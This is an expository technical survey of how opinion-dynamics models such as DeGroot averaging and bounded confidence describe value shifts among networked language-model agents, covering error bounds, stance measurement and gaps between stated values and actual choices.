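# Weighted averaging as a model of how AI agents revise their values

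## What does it mean for an agent to revise a value by averaging?

Opinion dynamics is the study of how people's views change as they influence one another. Its best-known models represent each person's view as a number that moves toward a weighted average of other people's numbers. For example, 0 might mean complete disagreement with a statement and 100 complete agreement. Psychologists, statisticians and sociologists built these models to explain how human groups come to agree, or fail to. Researchers now also apply them to AI agents, which are language models run with instructions, and often with memory and tools, that act or converse over many steps. These agents read one another's messages and notes, so what one agent favours can change what another favours. Averaging is about the simplest hypothesis for how this happens.

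A value is a lasting disposition to rank or choose some outcomes or actions over others. For example, an agent values privacy if it regularly protects a user's privacy even when that is less convenient. Most experiments record only an opinion score, the number a researcher assigns to an agent's stated position on one question. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Opinion dynamics* that modellers often formalise individual values in much the same way as opinions. This is convenient, but an agent can state one thing and do another, so a model that predicts scores well may still predict conduct poorly.

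### Where an agent's values can change

An agent can revise a value within a conversation. A language model produces each reply from its context, the text it is given at that moment. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026), each of 20 agents received its instructions, its own previous reply and its neighbours' replies in every round, then wrote a new opinion. Only the text changed between rounds, not the underlying model. Clearing the context removes such a shift unless it has been stored elsewhere.

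An agent keeps its value in memory. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes agent memory as a loop of writing, managing and reading. Several agents can share one memory, so one agent can pick up a preference that another wrote down, even if the two have never communicated.

An agent seldom reads the whole store, though. It sends a query and gets back the notes that match. Under the formal definition in *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026), memory affects the output only through what the query retrieves, so a note that no query finds has no effect. Retrieved notes can change what an agent does as well as what it states. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored preferences such as impatience or cost-consciousness in agents' memories, then gave the agents tasks to which those preferences did not apply. In all eight models, the agents'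 tool calls got worse at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories.

Agents also write notes about themselves through reflection, in which an agent examines its own actions and draws a lesson from them. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the Reflexion system, which prompts an agent to explain its error after a wrong solution and keeps the explanation as a memory. *From Storage to Experience* (2026) covers collaborative reflection, in which agents with different roles revise memory together.

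The last place is the model's parameters, the learned numbers inside the network. (Engineers also call these "weights", but below that word means only the weights in an average.) Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, changes the parameters. Character-LLM, one of the cases in *Empowering Real-World* (2025), fine-tunes a model on scripts and similar material to give it character traits. Day-to-day revision mostly happens elsewhere because, according to *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026), retraining after every session costs too much and fine-tuning on a handful of recent interactions erodes general ability.

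### The DeGroot model

Take n agents and write xᵢ(t) for the opinion score of agent i after t rounds. Each agent divides one unit of influence among all the agents, itself included. The share that agent i gives to agent j is wᵢⱼ; no share is negative, and each agent's shares add to 1. In every round all agents update at once:

xᵢ(t+1) = wᵢ₁x₁(t) + wᵢ₂x₂(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t)

If we stack the scores into a column x(t) and put the shares into a square matrix W with one row for each listener, the n equations become x(t+1) = Wx(t). The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed this rule in 1974 as a way for experts to pool their probability judgements. The psychologist J. R. P. French had used a special case of it in 1956.

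*A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) gives an example with three agents in a line. Agents 1 and 3 each split their weight equally between themselves and agent 2. Agent 2, in the middle, gives a third to each agent, including itself. The rows of W are (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (0, 1/2, 1/2). Suppose the question is how far privacy should outweigh convenience, and the agents start at 74, 100 and 0.

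| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 87 | 58 | 50 |
| 2 | 72.5 | 65 | 54 |
| Limit | 64 | 64 | 64 |

In round 1, agent 1 moves to (74 + 100)/2 = 87, agent 2 to (74 + 100 + 0)/3 = 58, and agent 3 to (100 + 0)/2 = 50. In round 2, the agents average the new scores in the same way.

The mean of the starting scores is 58, yet the group ends at 64. *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (Golub, 2025) explains why. Agreement is certain if a chain of influence leads from every agent to every other and the network does not cycle with a fixed period (one agent with some weight on itself is enough to rule that out). The final score is then c₁x₁(0) + … + cₙxₙ(0), an average of the initial scores in which cᵢ is agent i's eigenvector centrality. These centralities add to 1 and satisfy cⱼ = c₁w₁ⱼ + … + cₙwₙⱼ for every j, so an agent has high centrality when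 agents with high centrality listen to it. Here the centralities are 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7, and (2×74 + 3×100 + 2×0)/7 = 64. Agent 2's high score gets extra weight because both other agents listen to it.

How fast the group reaches agreement depends on the eigenvalues of W. An eigenvalue is the factor by which one round of averaging multiplies a particular pattern of scores. The largest is always 1 and corresponds to full agreement, which averaging doesn't change. The next largest in absolute value is called λ₂. Starnini and colleagues state that after t rounds, every agent's distance from the final score is at most C|λ₂|ᵗ, where C is a constant. In the example the eigenvalues are 1, 1/2 and −1/6, so λ₂ = 1/2, and the gap between agents 1 and 3 halves each round, from 74 to 37 to 18.5. In general, disagreement halves every ln 2/(−ln|λ₂|) rounds, which is one round here and between six and seven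 when λ₂ is 0.9. The model's predictions of speed and endpoint are separate, and Yazici and colleagues found roughly the predicted speed in their agents but not the predicted endpoint.

The communication network does not determine W, because an agent may receive a message and not be influenced by it. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates exposure from realised influence, and lets influence concentrate on a few prominent sources when an agent's attention is narrow. Its theoretical model still averages, but with different weights. So if an agent ignores half its neighbours, that is evidence against a particular W but not against averaging.

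### Stubbornness and bounded confidence

Real groups often go on disagreeing. The Friedkin-Johnsen model allows for this by giving each agent a permanent pull toward its own initial score:

xᵢ(t+1) = gᵢxᵢ(0) + (1 − gᵢ)[wᵢ₁x₁(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t)]

Here gᵢ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of that pull. Setting every gᵢ to 0 gives the DeGroot model. With gᵢ = 1/2 for all three agents in the example, the scores settle near 76, 81 and 27.

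A language model agent told to argue one side may drift toward its model default, the position the model takes when nobody has assigned it a view. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026) adds that default as one more fixed input, with its own share of the total weight.

Fixed inputs can also represent stored text in these equations. A note that never changes, and that agents keep retrieving, behaves like an agent with all its weight on itself. If such a note reaches every agent, directly or through others, and nothing else in the group is fixed, then in the DeGroot model all the agents' scores converge to the note's score, however small the weight on it. I doubt many designers of shared memories have this in mind.

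Bounded confidence gives a different account of disagreement: agents average only over scores close to their own. In the version of Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*, let Nᵢ(t) be the set of agents j, including i itself, for which |xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)| ≤ ε. The number ε is the confidence bound. All agents update together, each to the plain mean of its set:

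xᵢ(t+1) = (sum of xⱼ(t) over all j in Nᵢ(t)) / (number of agents in Nᵢ(t))

The Deffuant-Weisbuch model uses the same bound, but agents meet in random pairs. If agents i and j meet and |xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)| ≤ ε, then

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + μ[xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)]

and agent j moves toward agent i by the same rule. Otherwise neither moves. The step size μ is 1/2 when both go to the midpoint, the case that Lorenz (2007), in *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence*, takes as standard because in the basic model a different step size alters only how long the group takes to settle. With one bound for everybody, both models come to rest when any two scores are either equal or more than ε apart.

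The order of meetings can greatly affect the outcome. Suppose three agents start at 0, 25 and 50 with a bound of 30. Under Hegselmann-Krause, they move to 12.5, 25 and 37.5, which puts them all within range of one another, and they converge at 25 in the next round. Under Deffuant-Weisbuch with midpoint steps, if the agents at 0 and 25 meet first, both move to 12.5. The remaining agent is then 37.5 away, so the group stays split permanently.

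### What averaging commits one to

All of these models rest on two claims that are easy to run together. One is that a single number can stand for an agent's value on some matter. The other is that this number moves by averaging. Either can fail alone. If an agent's position is a choice among three unordered options, "halfway between" has no meaning and the question of averaging never arises. (Several numbers in place of one are less of a problem, since the same matrix W can average each of them.)

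People may not revise their opinions by averaging even when those opinions are clearly numbers. Mei, Bullo and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking the Micro-Foundation of Opinion Dynamics*, looked at online games in which groups of six people guessed quantities, saw each other's guesses and guessed again. The group's median predicted people's next guesses much better than its mean did, with a typical error about 46% lower in the game where they guessed the number of dots. The comparison gave all six players equal weight, so an average with different weights might still fit.

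Suppose the number is granted. Subtract xᵢ(t) from both sides of the DeGroot update and, because the shares add to 1, it becomes

xᵢ(t+1) − xᵢ(t) = wᵢ₁[x₁(t) − xᵢ(t)] + … + wᵢₙ[xₙ(t) − xᵢ(t)]

At a given weight, a source's pull is proportional to its distance from the agent's current value. Agent 2 in the example starts at 100, and the agent at 0 pulls it down by 33.3 points while the agent at 74 pulls it down by only 8.7, although both have the same weight. Mei and colleagues regard this as the weak point of the whole family of models, since a single manipulated agent can drag the others any distance by moving further away. Bounded confidence prevents this by ignoring sources more than ε away, but within that bound more distant sources still pull harder.

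The agents' influences are also additive. With fixed weights, a 10-point change in agent j's score changes agent i's next score by 10 × wᵢⱼ, whatever the other agents' scores are. A second agent's score therefore can't count double because it confirms the first agent's, or count for nothing because it repeats it.

Finally, an average cannot lie outside the range of its inputs, so in the DeGroot model the group's highest score never rises and its lowest never falls. This is probably the easiest of the commitments to test, because it holds for every W and so doesn't require estimating the weights. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that some model families do leave the initial range. Whether that refutes averaging depends on what counts as an input. If a model's default counts as one and lies outside the range of the agents' starting scores, it widens the permitted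 range.

### The rival rules, and why the choice matters

Three rules are alternatives to averaging. In discrete adoption, an agent either keeps its position or replaces it entirely with another. In argument exchange, agents share reasons, and each agent's position follows from the reasons it holds. In Bayesian updating, an agent revises its probabilities according to how likely the new evidence would be under each hypothesis.

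A single observed change often fits more than one of these models. If an agent at 40 hears from an agent at 70 and moves to 55, it may have averaged the two values, or it may have heard an argument that happened to move it 15 points. A case where both agents start at 80 is more informative. Averaging and adoption leave both at 80, while argument exchange can move both higher if each has a reason the other lacked. Under Bayesian updating, if each 80 is a percentage probability reached from even odds on independent evidence, the combined evidence supports a probability of about 94%.

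Whether a population of averaging agents ends up agreeing or divided can depend on small details of how they influence each other. In 1964 the psychologist Robert Abelson found that repeated averaging leads to consensus in any adequately connected network, and asked what assumptions would produce the lasting splits seen in real communities. Kurahashi-Nakamura, Mäs and Lorenz (2016), in *Robust Clustering in Generalized Bounded Confidence Models*, simulated 100 agents on a scale from 0 to 1, linking those whose starting opinions lay within 0.15 of each other. With those links fixed, the agents reached consensus. When the links followed current opinions instead, as bounded confidence requires, the population split into separate clusters and stayed that way. The clusters merged when agents outside the bound were given a one-in-a-thousand chance of influencing each other, a change that would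 be very hard to notice in any one agent's behaviour.

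## How close to averaging is close enough?

No AI agent follows an averaging formula exactly, so we need to know how much error a model can have and still be useful. The easiest error to measure is the one-step error, the difference between an agent's actual next score and the score the model predicts from the current state. But a model can have a small one-step error in every round and still be badly wrong about where a group's scores end up.

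Suppose a group of agents agrees on a score of 50 out of 100, but the language model they all run on has a default of 90, and each agent drifts 5% of the remaining distance toward it every round. The DeGroot model has no term for a default, so it predicts that nobody will move. Its error in predicting each round from the one before is 2 points at first and then shrinks. These errors add up because the drift is always in the same direction. After ten rounds the group is 16 points from where the model predicted it would be, and the gap eventually approaches 40.

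### A limit on accumulated error

Liu and colleagues compare the agents with a Friedkin-Johnsen model whose weights may change from round to round. They prove that the accumulated error is bounded when every agent stays partly attached to its initial score.

As before, gᵢ is agent i's pull toward its initial score, and λᵢ = 1 − gᵢ is the share of weight it puts on the current scores. (λᵢ is unrelated to the eigenvalue λ₂.) The largest of these shares is λ, and the largest one-step error any agent makes in any round is δ. If λ is below 1, every agent's actual score stays within δ/(1 − λ) of its score in the model.

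The proof tracks e(t), the largest gap between any agent's actual score and its score in the model. It starts at 0 because both have the same initial scores. In each round the agents add a new error of at most δ. The old gaps carry over, but averaging can't make the largest of them any larger, and anchoring shrinks it by a factor of λ or less. So e(t+1) ≤ δ + λe(t), and after t rounds

e(t) ≤ δ(1 + λ + λ² + … + λᵗ⁻¹) ≤ δ/(1 − λ)

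With δ = 0.02 and λ = 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, the gap is at most 0.02 after one round, 0.035 after two and 0.046 after three, and it never exceeds 0.08.

Without anchoring, λ is 1 and the gap has no ceiling. In the worst case, every agent lands δ too high in every round, and the gap after t rounds is δt. With an error of 0.02, the gap reaches half the scale in 25 rounds. Real errors may partly cancel. If they are independent from round to round and equally likely to go up or down, the typical drift grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so it is at most about 0.10 over 25 rounds. This cancellation isn't assured when agents share a model default, because the default pushes them all the same way.

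Averaging gradually removes errors that push agents apart, but it doesn't change an error that all the agents share. An unanchored model can therefore be right about how fast a group converges but wrong about the score it converges to, which is what Yazici and colleagues observed. An error's effect also depends on which agent makes it. In the three-agent example, a single 1-point slip by agent 2 moves the group's final score by 3/7 of a point, because 3/7 is that agent's centrality.

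The bound can't forecast a run if the weights depend on what the agents write. The model run uses weights computed from the record of the agents' own run, so in that case nobody knows them until the run is over. The bound can then show only that the run stayed close to some averaging process.

To measure δ, Liu and colleagues fitted every agent's λᵢ by least squares to the record of each finished run and kept the largest remaining error. A percentile would leave out the worst errors, and the proof requires a limit on all of them. The agents, which ran on Qwen2.5 models with 3 or 7 billion parameters, estimated an unknown number from noisy private signals, while a leader with a wrong answer held the most influential position. Some groups also had a prompt telling them to update only partially toward what others reported.

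In all 254 runs the gap stayed under the ceiling, by a median factor of 2.5. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because δ and λ came from the same run as the gap, so the theorem guarantees the result however the agents behave. The height of the ceiling is more informative. With the anchoring prompt, the median λ was 0.25 and the ceiling was below 250 in 99% of runs. Across all runs, the median λ was 0.61 and the ceiling was below 250 in only 70%. But groups that followed the wrong leader in this testbed typically missed the true number by about 42, so a ceiling near 250 rules out very little. For short discussions, the sum δ(1 + λ + λ² + …) is a better guide, since over four rounds it can't exceed 4δ.

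The groups' final estimates are better evidence for averaging. An influence-weighted average of the starting estimates accounted for 74% of the variation in the final estimates, while a plain average accounted for 28%.

### When errors shrink, add up or multiply

Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, replaces language model agents with statistical stand-ins that take little compute, and states a lemma about when a small error per step keeps a whole simulation accurate. The lemma covers update rules of any kind. Suppose one application of the model's update multiplies the distance between any two group states by at most a factor L. If the one-step error is at most δ, the accumulated error after T rounds is at most δ(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵀ⁻¹).

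The proof splits the next round's gap into two parts. The first is the new one-step error, which is at most δ. The second is the distance between the model's update of the agents' true state and its update of its own predicted state, which is at most L times the current gap. The gap starts at zero, and adding the two bounds each round gives the sum.

If L is below 1, the map is contracting and the error never exceeds δ/(1 − L). If L is exactly 1, the map is neutral and the limit is δT. If L is above 1, the map is expanding and the limit grows geometrically, as δ(Lᵀ − 1)/(L − 1). With δ = 0.02, the largest possible errors are:

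| Rounds | Contracting (L = 0.75) | Neutral (L = 1) | Expanding (L = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 3.73 |

Values range only from 0 to 1, so a limit of 3.73 rules nothing out. By Itkin's rule of thumb, the one-step error of an expanding map is informative for about 1/ln L rounds, which is five or six here.

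The anchored model of Liu and colleagues is contracting, with L = λ, and the DeGroot model is neutral. Averaging with weights that don't depend on the scores is never expanding, so it doesn't amplify small errors, but following the majority can. Itkin measured how agents running on DeepSeek-chat choose between two options after reading their peers' choices. The results imply that, near an even split, one round of updating multiplies a small majority's lead by about 1.9, so a model of such a group could get every agent nearly right and still predict the wrong winner.

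A similar calculation works for agents that hand work to one another in a fixed order. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, studied how factual errors spread through such workflows. In their model, the final error is the sum of the local errors, each carried along every message path to the output. This holds even if the local errors are biased or depend on one another, and it doesn't require contraction because a workflow ends after a set number of steps. They fitted each agent's response separately, then chained the fitted responses together to predict how strongly the whole system would react to an injected error. Across test conditions, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured reactions, compared with 0.47 for a direct regression. These results suggest that local measurements can predict a group's behaviour well enough to rank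 conditions, at least for facts.

### Why bounded confidence breaks the guarantee

Under bounded confidence, an arbitrarily small error can determine whether one agent listens to another. For example, in the Hegselmann-Krause model with a confidence bound of 0.30, three agents might start at 0, 0.30 and 0.60. The middle agent is within 0.30 of both others, so the scores move to 0.15, 0.30 and 0.45. All three are then within 0.30 of one another, so they all reach 0.30 in the second step.

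If the last agent starts at 0.61 instead, its distance from the middle agent is 0.31, just over the bound. The first two agents average with each other and the third stays where it is, which gives 0.15, 0.15 and 0.61. The two groups are now 0.46 apart, well over the bound, so the split is permanent.

A difference of 0.01 in one agent's starting score grows to 0.16 after a single step. Starting the agent at 0.6001 instead would still produce a difference of about 0.15. No value of L can bound this growth, because the starting difference can be arbitrarily small while the resulting difference stays near 0.15. The lemma therefore gives no guarantee, even for one round.

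Some protection returns when no pair of agents is near the bound beyond which they stop listening to each other. If the accumulated error in each agent's value is at most e, the distance between two agents can differ from its predicted value by at most 2e. So if every predicted distance is more than 2e from the bound, the model correctly predicts which agents listen to each other, and the update behaves like ordinary averaging. Anyone using this model to predict clusters should check that margin in every round.

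Recurring errors can also undo a split. Su, Chen and Hong (2015) added random noise to the model in *Noise Leads to Quasi-Consensus of Hegselmann-Krause Opinion Dynamics*. They proved that noise below a critical strength brings the whole group to quasi-consensus in finite time, meaning that all scores lie within the confidence bound of one another. *From classical to modern opinion dynamics* (2019) puts the critical strength at half the bound, or 0.15 in this example. Occasionally the noise moves an agent within the confidence bound of another cluster, and averaging then draws them together. Even tiny random errors would therefore eventually end the split between 0.15 and 0.61, though it might take a very long time.

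The sharp cutoff causes this trouble, which gets worse if scores change continuously instead of in rounds. Ceragioli and Frasca (2010), in *Continuous-time Discontinuous Equations in Bounded Confidence Opinion Dynamics*, note that the equations then become discontinuous. *Generalized solutions to bounded-confidence models* (2020) gives cases in which the same starting scores can evolve in more than one way. A softer rule avoids the jump. For example, Probine and colleagues multiply each weight by exp(−γd), where d is the distance between two agents' scores and γ sets how quickly influence fades with distance. But if γ is large, the update can still be expanding.

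### Standards for judging a fit

A model with enough adjustable weights can fit almost any data, so a fair test uses runs that were not used in the fitting. Probine and colleagues fitted their models on 24 runs for each combination of language model and topic, then tested them on eight others. They also compared a model with a few shared parameters to one with a separate weight for every link in the network. For Llama 3.1 agents discussing climate change, the separate weights cut the training error by about 3% but raised the error in the group's mean score on new runs from 0.249 to 0.310.

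The model should also beat one without social influence, in which each agent moves toward a default on its own. For Qwen3 agents discussing gun control, Probine and colleagues found a cumulative error in the mean of 0.503 for the model without social influence and 0.505 for the model with both averaging and a default. The DeGroot model, which has averaging but no default, had an error of 1.501. If an experimenter had compared the combined model only with the DeGroot model, its lower error would have looked like strong evidence for averaging.

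Before fitting anything, Itkin applies a related check, which is whether agents with no relevant behaviour would produce the same result. EconAgent, a simulated economy of language model agents, had reproduced Okun's law, the tendency of output to fall as unemployment rises, with a correlation of −0.918. Simulated workers who decided by coin flip produced −0.998, because the simulation computes output almost directly from the number of people working. Consensus among AI agents needs the same check, because copies of one model that all drift to its default will agree even without reading each other's messages.

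Per-step accuracy should also be compared with a baseline. If an experimenter records scores more often, each step gets smaller, and so does the one-step error of nearly any model, including one that predicts no change. A total of the one-step errors, such as the sum of residuals in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), doesn't show how well a model predicts where a group will finish. Probine and colleagues fitted their models to single steps but judged them over whole runs, by the mean, the variance and the distance between the predicted and actual distributions of scores. They needed more than one measure, because adding a default greatly improved predictions of the mean in most cases but did little for the variance.

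Finally, the tolerance (the largest one-step error that still counts as a good approximation) should depend on the question being asked. Suppose someone needs every agent's final score to within 0.05. If λ is 0.75, the bound of Liu and colleagues allows a one-step error of up to 0.0125. If there is no anchoring and the run lasts 20 rounds, the limit falls to 0.0025 in the worst case. A comparison between two designs can tolerate larger errors. Yu and colleagues derive a rule that the predicted order is certain to be right if the predicted difference exceeds the sum of the two error limits. If each limit is 0.08, a predicted difference above 0.16 is enough.

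If the question is whether a population will split, it makes more sense to run the model many times with random errors of the measured size and report how often the split appears, because no single tolerance will work. If the question is how an agent will behave, the tolerance depends on how close the agent's value is to the point where its behaviour changes. For example, if an agent shares a user's data whenever its privacy score falls below 50, an error of 2 points is harmless at a score of 80, but at 51 it could determine whether the agent shares the data.

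## Can an agent's value be written as one number?

The errors in the last section were all in scores. But agents produce text, which researchers have to turn into numbers before they can fit a model. A mistake in this step can later look like stubbornness, drift or social influence.

### Turning text into a score

A sentiment classifier rates how positive or negative a text sounds. It takes little compute, but it measures tone rather than the writer's position. Probine and colleagues reproduce a post by a Qwen3 agent about a child who walks into a classroom with a loaded gun. The post is bleak throughout, and the agent blames a lack of training and supervision more than the weapon. A classifier could rate the tone correctly without showing whether the agent wants stricter gun laws.

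Stance-aware embeddings address this problem. An embedding represents a text as a vector, and similar texts get vectors that point in similar directions. Ordinary embeddings mainly capture the topic, so a text for gun control and a text against it can look alike. A stance-aware model has had extra training to keep them apart. Probine and colleagues compare each post with two reference texts:

score = sim(post, text in favour) − sim(post, text against)

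Here sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. To check the scores, the researchers rated 100 posts about climate change by Llama 3.1 agents. The scores correlated moderately with these ratings. The scores were accurate for posts that strongly agreed that humans cause climate change, and noisier for sceptical posts. Rewording the reference texts mostly changed the scale of the scores.

Doubling every score doesn't affect the estimated weights, because a midpoint stays a midpoint, but a nonlinear scale can distort them. Suppose a tool reports x²/100 when an agent's true position is x. If two agents at 20 and 80 meet at 50, their scores start at 4 and 64 and end at 25. Because 25 is below the midpoint of 34, an experimenter would wrongly conclude that the lower agent had 65% of the influence. The rule that averaging never leaves the initial range still holds on a nonlinear scale,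 as long as higher positions get higher scores.

When an agent posts nothing during a time step, Probine and colleagues carry its last score forward. This treats silence as no change, which may inflate the weight that a fitted model puts on the agent's own current score. They also warn that the default they fitted may partly reflect the scoring method.

Another language model can act as judge. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, used one model to detect which of ten basic values a piece of advice touched on, and a second to mark whether the advice encouraged or discouraged each. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.62 between the judge and human annotators. Between two humans, it was 0.75 for detecting values and 0.81 for the full set of labels. A judge may also share a default with the agents it rates,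 and only a comparison with humans would expose that error.

The most direct method is to ask. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, had pairs of agents debate for five rounds and asked each agent, after every round, to rate a statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). They kept the question out of the agents' later context so that it couldn't affect the debate. They also didn't rely on a single answer. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and they took the expected value:

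score = (−2)p₋₂ + (−1)p₋₁ + 0p₀ + 1p₁ + 2p₂

An agent that answers +1 with probability 0.6 and +2 with probability 0.4 scores 1.4, the average of its answers weighted by probability. This score doesn't depend on which answer is sampled, but calculating it requires access to the probabilities.

Direct questions have their own bias, because some models tend to agree with any statement. Brockers and colleagues therefore asked about each statement and its negation, such as "Artificial intelligence is dangerous" and "Artificial intelligence is not dangerous". If an agent answers +1 to both, reversing the sign of the second answer and averaging gives 0, instead of the +1 from the first question alone. Llama leaned strongly toward agreement and Qwen toward disagreement, while GPT-4o-mini and Grok showed almost no bias. Some agents also didn't adopt the opinion in their instructions, even before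 the debate began, so it is safer to start the averaging model from measured scores than from assigned ones.

Even a perfectly accurate score may leave out part of what one agent passes to another. In *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026), an agent running on GPT-5.5 moved 0.18 points for each point of change in a neighbour's view when it saw that view as a number, and 0.35 points when it read an argument in prose. For DeepSeek, the shift was 0.43 points with numbers and 0.27 with prose. An influence weight measured with numbers may therefore be wrong for agents that converse in prose.

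### What a middling score can hide

An agent can score 0 because it is firmly neutral or because it has no settled view. Brockers and colleagues separate these cases by the Shannon entropy of the answer probabilities:

H = −(p₋₂ log₂ p₋₂ + … + p₂ log₂ p₂)

Entropy is 0 bits when one answer is certain and highest when all answers are equally likely. All three agents below have a score of 0.

| Agent | Probabilities of −2, −1, 0, +1, +2 | Entropy |
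|---|---|---|
| Firmly neutral | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0 bits |
| Torn between extremes | 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0.5 | 1 bit |
| Undecided | 0.2 each | 2.32 bits |

Neutral scores from Mixtral, GPT-4o-mini and Grok mostly came from firm neutrality, while those from Llama, Qwen and DolphinMixtral (a version of Mixtral with its alignment training undone) mostly came from indecision.

The higher an agent's entropy, the more its next change in score varied, with correlations from 0.38 for Llama to 0.95 for Qwen. An averaging model that uses only scores makes the same prediction for a firm agent and an undecided one if they have the same score and the same neighbours. A simulation that includes random errors should probably give undecided agents larger ones. But a constant amount of noise for each topic accounted for most of the variation in the changes in score.

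Entropy can also distinguish between changes that produce the same average score. Suppose an agent certain of −2 debates one certain of +2 and afterwards has an average score of 0. It may now always answer 0, which gives an entropy of 0. Or it may be equally likely to answer −2 or +2, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. Averaging predicts the score correctly in both cases, but in the second the agent never gives a moderate answer.

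### Values with linked parts

Many values cover several questions. An agent that values privacy may have views on consent, on how long to keep data and on when to share it, and each of these can move separately. Averaging extends naturally to such values if each question gets its own score. Yang tested this with ratings on four axes. Most models moved about halfway toward the neighbour on each axis, and a straight line fitted their answers almost perfectly. Claude was the exception, moving between 0.12 and 0.44 of the way depending on the axis. If an agent's openness differs that much between axes, each axis needs its own matrix of weights.

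The axes may also affect one another. Li, Luo and Chu (2025), in *Bounded-Confidence Models of Multi-Dimensional Opinions with Topic-Weighted Discordance*, let disagreement on one topic close an agent's ears on another. For K topics, they define the distance between agents i and j on topic k as

dₖ = ω|difference on topic k| + ((1 − ω)/K) × (sum of the differences on all K topics)

The number ω, between 0 and 1, sets how much topic k counts by itself. Suppose there are two topics, ω is 1/2 and the confidence bound is 0.2. Two agents differ by only 0.1 on privacy but by 0.8 on free speech. Their distance on privacy is 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.275, which is above the bound, so they ignore each other even on privacy. A researcher who recorded only the privacy scores would see two close agents failing to influence each other, and might reject bounded confidence for the wrong reason. In simulations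 by Li and colleagues, linking the topics changed the outcome significantly when the starting opinions were correlated across topics.

Logical links cause a different problem. Suppose three agents must decide whether to share a user's location with the emergency services. All three accept that they should share it if and only if the user is in danger and the danger justifies the intrusion.

| | User is in danger | Danger would justify it | Share the location |
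|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent 2 | yes | no | no |
| Agent 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each agent is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects what follows from them. If "yes" is 100 and "no" is 0, averaging gives 67 for each condition and 33 for the conclusion. These numbers are consistent as probabilities, because two conditions that each hold two-thirds of the time may hold together only a third of the time. The contradiction appears when an agent has to act and rounds each score to yes or no.

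Averaging can break a link between numbers, even without rounding, if the link involves multiplication. Suppose one agent puts the chance of a data leak at 0.9 and the resulting damage at 10, and another puts them at 0.1 and 90. Both expect damage of 9. Averaging each item separately gives a chance of 0.5, damage of 50 and expected damage of 9, although 0.5 × 50 is 25. An agent could avoid this error by averaging only the chance and the damage and then multiplying the results, but its expected damage would then be 25, far above the 9 that both agents started with.

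How often contradictions arise depends on agents' starting beliefs. Wenmackers, Vanpoucke and Douven (2014), in *Probability of Inconsistencies in Theory Revision*, studied agents that mark each possible state of the world as 1 (possible) or 0 (ruled out), then average their marks with those of similar agents and round. If three agents each accept a different single state, every average is 1/3, every mark rounds to 0, and the agents rule out every possible state. An agent's probability of reaching this contradiction in one round of updating was below 2%, and it fell further with more issues or larger groups. That calculation assumes that agents pick their starting beliefs independently and that every consistent set of beliefs is equally likely. Agents built on the same language model will often violate both assumptions.

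### Stated opinions and actual choices

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which are inferred from their choices. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, apply the distinction to language models by comparing the principles a model endorses in general with its decisions in concrete cases. The two often differ. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, found substantial gaps between stated values and actions in six models, and the gaps varied with the value, the culture and the topic.

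Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models a standard questionnaire on ten values, then had them choose between courses of action in 3,000 situations from Reddit. Questionnaire scores and choices had a correlation of only 0.32, so the scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in the choices. For 47 people, the correlation was 0.41. Rewording the prompts changed the models' questionnaire scores by 9.3% on average and their choices by 2.5%. In experiments on influence, changes in wording may therefore explain more of a shift in questionnaire scores than of a shift in choices.

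Step-by-step reasoning doesn't reliably bring a model's advice closer to the values it says it would encourage. Rakshit and colleagues asked four models which values to encourage in each situation and compared the answers with the advice the models then gave. The match was between 0.44 and 0.48 on a measure where random labels would score about 0.30. When the models reasoned step by step before advising, the match fell for three of the four. Errors by the judge model probably account for some of the mismatch, but they can't easily explain why reasoning made it worse.

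The gap between a model's stated values and its choices also depends on how researchers ask. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared rankings of 16 values across 24 models. A model's stated ranking often matched its forced choices in dilemmas better when it could answer "equal" or "depends" while stating its preferences and those answers were left out of the ranking. For one Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. When the dilemmas allowed the same answers too, many correlations fell to zero or below because few decisive choices remained. Forced choices can therefore produce a ranking where a model has no firm preference, much as a score of 0 can hide indecision.

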